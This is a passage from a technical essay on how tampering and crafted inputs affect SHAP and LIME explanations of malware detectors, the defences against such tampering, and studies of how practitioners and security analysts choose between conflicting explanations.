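The comparisons so far assumed that the detector is the one its developers meant to train. Security teams can't always assume this, because attackers who profit from missed detections have a reason to tamper with it. An analyst who suspects tampering might hope that SHAP's uniqueness theorem makes it harder to mislead than LIME.

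### Where tampering enters the calculation

A SHAP value depends on the model, the background data that fill in absent features, and the file being explained. Altered training data change the model, and also change the background data if the analyst draws background files from the same collection. Altering the model directly leaves the background data and the file unchanged. A crafted input changes only the file, and the detector may be untampered with. Warnecke and colleagues warn that crafted inputs could also make the explanation misleading, corrupt it or slow it down.

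A change in the background data is easy to overlook. The earlier detector scores $0.6A+0.4C$, where A is high entropy. For a file with both indicators, interventional SHAP gives A 0.6 times the share of background files that lack it. If half lack it, A gets 0.3 and ranks ahead of C, which gets 0.2. If packed files come to dominate the collection, so that only 10% lack high entropy, A gets 0.06 and ranks behind C, even though the detector and the file are unchanged. This could happen by accident or by design, so it makes sense to keep a fixed set of vetted background files separate from the training data.

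In all these cases the Shapley formula stays the same. Lin, Covert and Lee (2023), in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, write the attributions as

$$\phi=Av$$

where $v$ lists the scores of all the coalitions and $A$ is a fixed table of weights. Tampering can change $v$ but not $A$, and the Shapley axioms are properties of $A$.

### The four axioms on an altered detector

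The three-indicator example detector adds 0.6 if a file has A, B or both, and 0.2 if it has C, the suspicious import. Suppose somebody alters it so that every file with C scores 0.1 and all other files keep their old scores. The table gives the Shapley values for a file with A, B and C. It also includes D, the short import list, which both versions ignore. The middle row gives the Shapley values of a separate game, in which each coalition's value is the change in its score.

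| Game | A | B | C | D | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original detector | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Change in the scores | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.5 | 0 | −0.7 |
| Altered detector | 0.2 | 0.2 | −0.3 | 0 | 0.1 |

Efficiency holds because the last row adds up to 0.1, the altered detector's score for the file. The axiom only requires the attributions to add up to the score of the detector being explained, so it can't show that the file should score 0.8.

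Symmetry holds because A and B still make the same difference to every coalition. If the alteration had made their contributions differ, the axiom would still have held, because it would no longer have required equal values.

The dummy axiom holds because D, which neither version uses, gets zero in both.

Additivity holds because the first two rows add up to the third. It ensures that the explanation absorbs the alteration without any contradiction.

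A negative value for a suspicious import would give an analyst good reason to investigate this detector, but the axioms would have held whatever the value was. Lin and colleagues note that researchers have also built classifiers whose LIME and SHAP explanations hid the feature the classifiers relied on. The exact Shapley values of such a classifier also satisfy all four axioms, because the theorem covers every game. Satisfying the axioms is therefore no evidence that a model hasn't been tampered with. If a SHAP explanation does violate an axiom, for instance because the attributions don't add up, the likely cause is sampling error or a bug.

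The axioms affect how far an alteration can move the attributions. Suppose that with ten features only the baseline score rises, by 0.5. Efficiency requires the Shapley values to fall by 0.5 in total, so each falls by 0.05. Each Banzhaf value falls by only 0.001, because the Banzhaf value gives the empty coalition no more weight than any other. Lin and colleagues prove that, for a given total change in the coalition scores (the square root of the sum of squares), the Banzhaf value has the smallest worst-case change among symmetric averages of marginal contributions. The Shapley value has the smallest among averages that satisfy efficiency. This gives someone worried about tampering a reason to give up efficiency, but a modest one, because Lin and colleagues' bounds are equal for the two values if we instead limit the largest change in any one coalition's score.

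### What agreement and disagreement say about tampering

If the axioms can't reveal tampering, a disagreement between SHAP and LIME might. That depends on how much more often the methods disagree on tampered models than on untampered ones.

Consider a hypothetical case with invented percentages. One model in a hundred is tampered with, and the top features from SHAP and LIME disagree on 50% of honest models and 60% of tampered ones. After a disagreement, the probability of tampering is

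$$\frac{0.01\times0.6}{0.01\times0.6+0.99\times0.5}\approx0.012$$

The disagreement has raised the probability of tampering from 1% to about 1.2%. Agreement would have lowered it to 0.8%. Disagreement would be useful evidence of tampering only if it were rare on untampered models. If it occurred on 5% of them, the same calculation would give about 11%, but the methods disagree far too often on ordinary detectors for a 5% rate to be realistic.

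Checking more files doesn't necessarily help. Ten independent disagreements would raise the probability to about 6%, but disagreements on one detector are not independent. If two of its features are redundant, that alone can make the methods disagree on every packed file. It is better to compare the detector with an earlier version that the team trusts. A sudden rise in disagreement after an update is worth investigating, though ordinary retraining could also cause it.

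Sarpong and Commey propose a sequence of checks before treating a disagreement as real. The analyst first confirms that both methods explain the same output using the same features, then compares their value functions and baselines, and then measures each method's sampling error by comparing it with a run that uses more samples. A disagreement that survives these checks is real, but it isn't evidence of tampering, because detectors that haven't been tampered with can produce one too.

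Developers sometimes rely too much on agreement between explanations. Pandey and colleagues call their 91.4% agreement rate strong evidence that their explanations are consistent across model architectures. *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI-Based Systems* (2025) describes a system that labels descriptions of attacks, and states that agreement between SHAP and LIME confirms that an explanation "is not an artifact of a single method". The explanation could still be an artifact of both methods. In the versions that Warnecke and colleagues tested, LIME and SHAP make the same kind of altered copies of the input and differ only in how they weight them. If a model's scores on those copies are misleading, both explanations can be wrong in the same way. Agreement with a test that uses only real files would be more reassuring.

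### Value functions that stay close to real data

Interventional SHAP uses the detector's scores on hybrid files, some of which no real program could produce. An accuracy test on real files doesn't check these scores. One defence is to choose a value function that gives these scores little or no influence.

Lin and colleagues show that conditional SHAP gives similar attributions to detectors that score realistic files similarly. If two detectors' scores differ by at most 0.01 on every realistic file, their conditional coalition scores also differ by at most 0.01. A Shapley value averages differences between pairs of coalition scores, so no feature's attribution can differ by more than 0.02 between the detectors. Interventional SHAP gives the same guarantee only if the detectors are this close on every possible input, including the hybrids.

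The guarantee assumes that the conditional averages are exact and that the detectors agree on all realistic files, which a test set cannot establish. Yeh and colleagues altered a sex-biased income model in an experiment on census data. The altered model made the same prediction as the original on over 99% of test points, but the share of attribution that conditional SHAP gave to sex fell by more than half. That share fell only slightly under their own joint baseline method.

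Conditional SHAP can also be more sensitive to crafted inputs. Lin and colleagues' bound for interventional SHAP depends on how quickly the model's score can change as the input changes. Their bound for conditional SHAP also depends on how quickly the likely values of the absent features change, and these can change very quickly when features are closely related. Neither bound applies to the tree ensembles common in malware detection, because their scores jump at each threshold.

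Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023), in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*, propose a compromise called ManifoldShap. It makes the same hybrids as interventional SHAP but averages only over those inside a region $\mathcal Z$ of realistic inputs:

$$v(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S,X_{\bar S})\mid(x_S,X_{\bar S})\in\mathcal Z\bigr]$$

The model's behaviour outside $\mathcal Z$ then has no effect on the explanation. The test used classifiers that relied on race for realistic inputs but had been altered on other inputs. On two datasets about crime, ManifoldShap ranked race first for most of the 500 cases and never ranked an unrelated feature first. Interventional and conditional SHAP both ranked unrelated features first more often than race. However, the defence and the altered classifiers used the same region $\mathcal Z$, so ManifoldShap was bound to ignore the alteration. A real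 defender would have to guess the region's boundary.

Restricting the hybrids also makes the explanation less accurate about the model. In a simulation with two correlated features, of which the model used only one, ManifoldShap ranked the unused feature first for 4% of inputs, while interventional SHAP never did. The effect can be larger, as in the earlier example where high entropy (A) and an odd section name (B) always occur together. Discarding the unrealistic hybrids there produces exactly the conditional game, which gives B 0.15 even though the detector never reads it.

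All of these methods need to tell realistic inputs from unrealistic ones. Sarpong and Commey point out that this usually requires another model, which somebody must also validate. *Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers* (2022) instead uses anomaly detection to recognise models that manipulate their explanations. It found SHAP easier to defend than LIME because SHAP's altered copies are more realistic, but noted that collecting realistic reference samples can be expensive.

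A more basic problem for malware is that ManifoldShap is defined only for files inside $\mathcal Z$, so it can't explain a crafted file that looks unlike ordinary programs. Like the robustness axiom, it also gives less weight to the detector's behaviour on rare files, which a defender may most need to see. I would therefore report interventional SHAP alongside any restricted version and treat a large gap between them as a reason to test the detector, although correlated features also cause such gaps.

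### Explanations with formal guarantees

Formal guarantees can cover the calculation, the effect of changes to the input, or the verdict itself, and they help against different problems.

*Verified SHAP* (Boetius, Bassan and colleagues, 2026) guarantees the calculation by computing upper and lower bounds on a neural network's exact SHAP values. Its program sorts coalitions into groups and bounds a feature's marginal contribution within each group. In the original example detector, A contributes between 0 and 0.6, so its Shapley value must lie in that range. Splitting the coalitions by whether they contain B gives two groups, each with half the total weight. A always contributes 0.6 in one group and 0 in the other, so its value is exactly 0.3, and the program doesn't need to split the coalitions by C.

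This saves a lot of work on some networks. The program found exact values for a dataset with 25 features, which form about 33 million coalitions, in a median of 316 seconds. It took 13 seconds to bound every value to within 10% of the network's output for a dataset with 60 features. It failed to find tight bounds for three other datasets with fewer than 60 features, so it could not handle a detector with 2,568 separate features, although an analyst could group them. The bounds rule out sampling error as the cause of a disagreement but not tampering, because bounds computed on a tampered network apply to that network's SHAP values.

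Other guarantees concern crafted inputs. *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025) adds random noise to an image many times and certifies which pixels keep their status in the explanation when the image changes slightly. The technique works with any attribution method, but a small change to a program's imported functions is harder to define than a small change to a pixel's brightness. *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions* (2025) describes the literature on certified explanations as "still emergent".

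An explanation that changes with the input isn't necessarily at fault, either. In *Rethinking Robustness*, Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025) object that the usual robustness tests largely ignore differences in the model's output, so people who use them can mistake a weakness of the network for a fault in the attribution method. For example, under the efficiency axiom, if a small edit changes the detector's score while the baseline stays the same, the attributions have to change too.

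Sufficient sets, which guarantee a verdict whatever values the other features take, offer more protection against a tampered model. If changing one feature of a file would reverse the verdict, every sufficient set must contain that feature, because otherwise the verdict could change while the set stayed fixed. This holds whether or not the model has been tampered with. SHAP has no such guarantee, and in the earlier detector example it gave a relevant feature a value of zero. Sufficient sets can also help detect tampering. If a single odd string guarantees a benign verdict regardless of what else the file contains, the defender has found either a backdoor or a serious flaw.

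The guarantee requires a proof. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) compared verified sufficient sets for neural networks with explanations from two faster heuristic methods, and at most 25% of the heuristic explanations were sufficient. Malware analysts may find proofs easier to obtain for tree ensembles, for which *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026) lists several approaches based on automated solvers.

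### Testing the detector and its training data

A defender can also test the detector on real files without using an explanation. To check whether it relies on section names, the defender can rename a section in a working program, confirm that the program still runs, and compare the detector's scores before and after the change. This avoids unrealistic hybrids, but it tests only the properties the defender thinks to change.

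Random testing can miss rare behaviour. If a detector misjudges one file in 10,000, a random sample of 10,000 files has a 63% chance of including at least one misjudged file, and a sample of about 30,000 has a 95% chance. The defender also needs correct labels to recognise the mistake. If the detector misjudges only files with a property that an attacker chose, an ordinary collection may contain no such files.

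It may therefore be easier to look for the problem in the training data. In *Model-agnostic clean-label backdoor mitigation in cybersecurity environments*, Severi, Kratkiewicz and colleagues (2024) address poisoned samples whose labels are unchanged, so checking the labels would not expose them. Their defence clusters the training samples on a selected subset of features, then scores the clusters repeatedly to isolate suspicious ones. They tested it on neural networks and boosted trees that classify malware and network flows, and report that it mitigates the attacks while preserving the models' usefulness. The defence does not address models altered after training.

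### Explaining a successful evasion

When a crafted file has evaded an untampered detector, an analyst may want an explanation to show which changes caused the evasion. *Explanation-Guided Diagnosis of Machine Learning Evasion Attacks* (Amich and Eshete, 2021) compared the features that attacks had changed with the features that explanations highlighted afterwards, across several kinds of malware and image classifiers. On average, the two were only weakly correlated in 45% of a model's evasive samples. About 36% of the changes to features supported the original, correct verdict.

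Amich and Eshete treat the weak correlations as information about the attacks that an overall success rate doesn't show. The choice of reference may also contribute to the weak correlations. Suppose an attacker removes A and B from the example file, which lowers its score from 0.8 to 0.2. With a blank reference file, SHAP gives C 0.2 and A and B zero, because A and B are absent from both the modified file and the reference. The explanation correctly accounts for the remaining score but leaves out both features the attacker removed.

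If the analyst has the original file, it can serve as the reference instead. SHAP then gives A and B −0.3 each and C zero. The axioms are useful here because the dummy axiom gives unchanged features no credit and efficiency makes the attributions add up to the whole fall of 0.6.

Explanations can also help detect crafted inputs. *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness of IoT Intrusion Detection via SHAP-Based Attribution Fingerprinting* (2025) feeds the SHAP values of malicious network traffic into a second model, which learns to separate ordinary samples from adversarial ones. For this purpose, the attributions don't have to be faithful in any of the senses discussed earlier, as long as their patterns differ between the two kinds of traffic. The patterns depend on the intrusion detector, so its operators would probably have to retrain the second model whenever they update the detector.

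## How practitioners choose between conflicting explanations

Some practitioners already use mathematical theory to choose between conflicting explanations. The main evidence is a study by Krishna and colleagues, first posted in 2022 and published in 2024. They interviewed data scientists, measured how much explanation methods disagree, and asked people to choose between explanations that conflicted.

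### How often explanations conflict

The 25 interviewees worked at three US companies in technology and financial services, and all used methods such as LIME and SHAP in their daily work. Twenty-two (88%) almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 (84%) had often seen the methods disagree.

Krishna and colleagues then compared LIME, KernelSHAP and four gradient methods. How much the methods disagreed depended heavily on the data. When each feature was a segment of an image, LIME and KernelSHAP had a rank correlation of about 0.90. When each feature was a word in a news sentence, most pairs of methods agreed on which word belonged in a given position for fewer than one in ten of the top 11 positions. On these sentences, LIME's average rank correlation with the other methods was 0.273, and KernelSHAP's was 0.113.

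The researchers in this study increased the number of samples until the explanations stopped changing much, so sampling noise probably explains less of the disagreement than it did in Warnecke and colleagues' security tests. The number of features may matter more. The images probably had only a few segments each, since 50 altered copies were enough for stable results, while the average sentence had about 44 words. A malware detector with thousands of features is more like the sentences. But for tabular data, going from 7 to 128 features made no drastic difference overall, although LIME and KernelSHAP agreed much less with the gradient methods on the largest dataset.

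Explanation methods disagreed at least as much for a neural network as for logistic regression. Krishna and colleagues suggest that complex models make it harder for any method to find the true explanation. Another possibility is that complex models contain more interactions between features, which can make even exact explanations disagree.

### Which explanations people picked

The choice study also had 25 participants, 13 from academia and 12 from industry. It used a neural network that predicted defendants' scores on COMPAS, a commercial algorithm for estimating the risk of reoffending, from seven features such as age and number of earlier crimes. Each participant saw five pairs of explanations. If they thought a pair disagreed, they said which explanation they would rely on, or answered "it depends".

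When explanations conflicted, participants answered "it depends" 38% of the time. KernelSHAP was the most popular method, picked in 66.7% of the conflicts that involved it. Participants picked Gradient times Input, which multiplies the model's slope by the feature's value, in only 7%. The preference for KernelSHAP was stronger in industry (80%) than in academia (60%).

Of the reasons participants gave, 33% were that one method was inherently better because of its theory, its stability or its more recent publication. Another 32% were that an explanation matched the participant's intuition, and 23% were that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data. Industry participants cited a method's theory or publication more often than academics did (42% versus 25%).

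Some people treat theory as a tie-breaker, but it wasn't the main reason for choosing KernelSHAP. The most common reasons were that it suited tabular data (36%) and was familiar (25%). Only 14% of the reasons given were that it was a better algorithm, for instance because it was more rigorous than LIME in theory. Theory and publication mattered much more for integrated gradients, where 86% of the reasons were that its paper was better. One participant called it more rigorous than a rival "based on the paper and axioms".

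A method's more recent publication date is no evidence that its explanation is right. Appealing to axioms is more reasonable, but it can't settle a conflict between integrated gradients and KernelSHAP, because each has its own uniqueness theorem. Between KernelSHAP and the idealised LIME, the argument from axioms depends on the efficiency axiom.

The instructions may have influenced practitioners' choices, because they made KernelSHAP and integrated gradients sound like improvements on older methods. They described KernelSHAP as a combination of LIME and Shapley values, and integrated gradients as a gradient method modified to satisfy two axioms.

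It is also not entirely clear which conflicts participants saw. According to the main text, the researchers selected examples with high disagreement, but according to an appendix, they selected the example with the highest rank correlation for each pair, which would favor agreement. The appendix may contain an error, since in 68% of their answers participants said the explanations mostly or completely disagreed.

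If the researchers spread the pairs evenly, participants made only about 40 choices in conflicts involving KernelSHAP. The margin of error would be about 15 percentage points even if these choices were independent, which they weren't, because the same people made several of them. The 66.7% also covers conflicts with all five other methods, so it isn't the rate at which people preferred SHAP to LIME. Twelve of the participants had also taken part in the interviews, so the two parts of the study don't provide fully separate evidence.

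A list of seven facts about a defendant is also very different from the input to a malware detector. Most people have some idea of how earlier crimes should affect a risk score, but few have any intuition about a hashed slot for imported functions. Security analysts might therefore rely less on intuition and more on theory or habit, but we can't tell from the study.

Most importantly, the researchers had no independent way to establish which explanation was right, so they couldn't check whether the popular choices were good ones. Popularity can also sustain itself. *A Perspective on Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods* (Salih, Raisi-Estabragh and colleagues, 2023) found that SHAP and LIME had the most GitHub stars among ten common explanation methods, and noted that most developers look at the stars before choosing a tool.

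Of the 19 participants who also answered questions about their own work, 14 had encountered disagreements between explanations. Seven of them used personal rules of thumb, such as picking a favourite method or the one with the best-documented software. Five had no clear way to decide, and two used a measure such as fidelity. The paper's headline figure, that 86% relied on ad hoc rules or were unsure, therefore refers to 12 of these 14 people.

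A participant who chose "it depends" gave one of the better answers. They first wanted to know whether the purpose was to compare the person with a baseline or to understand the model's local behaviour. SHAP is better suited to the first purpose, and LIME with a narrow kernel to the second.

### Whether explanations help security analysts

An analyst might not care which method is more faithful if either one leads to better decisions. The evidence that either does is weak, and none of the studies below had analysts choose between conflicting SHAP and LIME explanations.

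Weerts, van Ipenburg and Pechenizkiy (2019), in *A Human-Grounded Evaluation of SHAP for Alert Processing*, tested whether SHAP helps people recognise false alarms. In their first experiment, 102 students judged whether a model had correctly predicted that a person earned more than $50,000 a year. They saw each case first without SHAP values and then with them. Their accuracy was 59% without SHAP and 61% with it, which was not a statistically significant difference. A further test ruled out a change of five percentage points or more. SHAP also didn't reduce the mental effort students reported. A second experiment with a different design found no significant improvement.

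Sampling error can't explain the first experiment's result, because the researchers used an exact algorithm for tree ensembles. The model had only five features, though, so the students could easily inspect them all without help. The students also had to judge whether the model was right, which the axioms don't address. According to their written reflections, they treated an intuitive explanation as evidence for the prediction and discounted the model's confidence when an explanation seemed odd. That strategy fails when the model makes a correct prediction for unfamiliar reasons or a wrong prediction for plausible reasons.

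The most direct evidence about SHAP and LIME for security alerts comes from *Towards XAI in the SOC* (2022), in which Eriksson and Grov interviewed ten people who worked in or supported a security operations centre. The interviewees compared a conventional alert, triggered by a hand-written rule, with alerts from a neural network. They saw the network's alerts without an explanation, with LIME and with SHAP. Each explanation listed the top three features.

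Participants valued the new information, and one said the lists included features they would never have thought of checking. As a group, however, they saw no advantage in analysis time and thought the network's alerts required more skill. Many wanted to understand the model better than SHAP or LIME allowed. Eriksson and Grov recorded opinions but did not measure decisions, so we don't know whether the unexpected features helped. An unexpected feature might be a real sign of an attack, or the network might have learned a quirk of its training data.

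More recent studies suggest that analysts often want something other than a feature attribution. Rastogi, Pant and colleagues (2025), in *Too Much to Trust?*, surveyed 248 people who work in security operations centres and interviewed 24. For urgent work, the interviewees wanted known signs of compromise, links to related alerts and advice on what to do next, and they rarely mentioned graphs of feature contributions. Senior analysts who hunt for hidden threats had more use for details of the model.

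For a failed login, SHAP or LIME might highlight the words "invalid user" and "admin". Rastogi and colleagues would instead tell the analyst that the same address had tried to log in to several machines, that "admin" is not a valid account on this one, and that the pattern matches a known campaign. The classifier may never have received much of this information, in which case no attribution method could supply it. The survey *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) also lists poor integration into analysts' tools and explanations that don't correspond to security concepts among the most persistent barriers.

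Analysts' trust in an explanation is a poor guide to its accuracy. Rastogi and colleagues found that analysts would accept explanations that seemed relevant and backed by evidence even when the model was less accurate. Analysts could therefore trust an explanation that names familiar warning signs whether or not the detector used them.

The format of an explanation can affect decisions. In *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces*, Rajhans (2026) had 12 analysts and 12 graduate students judge simulated alerts with four kinds of explanation.

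| Explanation | Correct decisions | Average time | Trust score (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence display | 65% | 18.4 s | 54.2 |
| Short written reason | 71% | 16.7 s | 62.7 |
| What would change the verdict | 78% | 21.2 s | 71.4 |
| Confidence display with optional reason | 82% | 19.1 s | 77.9 |

The difference between the last two formats was not statistically significant. Rajhans, who works for a security company, did not include SHAP, LIME or a condition without explanations, so the results don't show that explanations are better than none. But the third format did well by answering a definite question that an analyst can also test directly on a real detector.

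Analysts' own reasons are also not a reliable standard for choosing between SHAP and LIME. In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) gave 12 full-time analysts six cases based on real alarms from their own operations centre. The analysts correctly separated true from false alarms in 83% of their answers, but only 39% of their explanations identified the actual cause. Neither expertise nor confidence predicted who would explain the alarms well.

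This evidence comes from a small group of analysts at one centre, who were explaining network events rather than a classifier's score. Even so, it is a warning against choosing whichever attribution matches an expert's reasons, since the expert may have reached the right verdict for the wrong reason.

### What to report with a ranking

Better reporting would let readers see why two explanations conflict. In July 2026, Sarpong and Commey proposed a ten-item checklist for studies that use feature attributions. The last column of the table applies each item to conflicts between SHAP and LIME.

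| Item | What to report | What it could reveal about a conflict |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Model, training and output | The methods explain different models, or one explains the score and the other the label |
| 2 | Features and display | One method groups features that the other separates, or one list hides the signs |
| 3 | Baseline or reference data | The methods compare the file with different things |
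| 4 | Value function or perturbation distribution | The methods fill in absent features differently |
| 5 | Path or coalition strategy | The methods sample or weight coalitions differently |
| 6 | Axioms satisfied | LIME's numbers need not add up to the score |
| 7 | Number of samples, random seeds and uncertainty | The conflict is no larger than the difference between two runs of one method |
| 8 | Sanity checks | A method gives similar explanations even after someone randomises the model |
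| 9 | Faithfulness and stability scores | Each method does well on a different test |
| 10 | Known failure modes | Correlated features may have affected the result |

Items 1 to 5 and item 7 are the most useful for finding the cause of a disagreement. Pandey and colleagues' 91.4% agreement rate seems to come from comparing explanations of two different models, which item 1 would have made obvious. Item 1 would also have settled whether Mohseni and colleagues retrained their trees after adding duplicate features. Item 7 would have required Warnecke and colleagues to report how many samples SHAP used. Mohseni and colleagues argue that a SHAP explanation of malware needs a stated data distribution, which items 3 and 4 cover, and validation by domain experts.

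Item 6 can't help resolve a conflict over a particular file. In Sarpong and Commey's worked example for a credit-risk model, the entry for this item lists seven properties that SHAP satisfies, from efficiency to consistency. The same entry would be correct for every prediction by every tree ensemble explained in that way.

The checklist also has a gap in its coverage of LIME. Item 4 covers how LIME makes its altered copies but not the kernel width, so two reports could give the same answer to item 4 and still have opposite rankings, as can happen on the detector with redundant indicators. Item 5 covers weights, but its examples are all versions of SHAP. I would add LIME's kernel width and, for tabular data, the number of bins.

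Sarpong and Commey present the checklist as a proposal, not an agreed standard, and don't test whether it helps people resolve conflicts. The checklist is too long to read during an urgent alert, but most of the answers stay the same from one alert to the next, so a security team could record them once per detector version. Rastogi and colleagues similarly recommend that systems log which model produced an explanation, when, and with what settings, because senior analysts need to trace and reproduce explanations for reports.

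The alert could then include a short note about any remaining conflict, written so that an analyst could act on it without knowing what SHAP or LIME is. For the example file, the note might read: "If you change only one thing, removing the suspicious import lowers the score most. High entropy and the odd section name matter more to the total score, but either one is enough, so removing only one of them has no effect."
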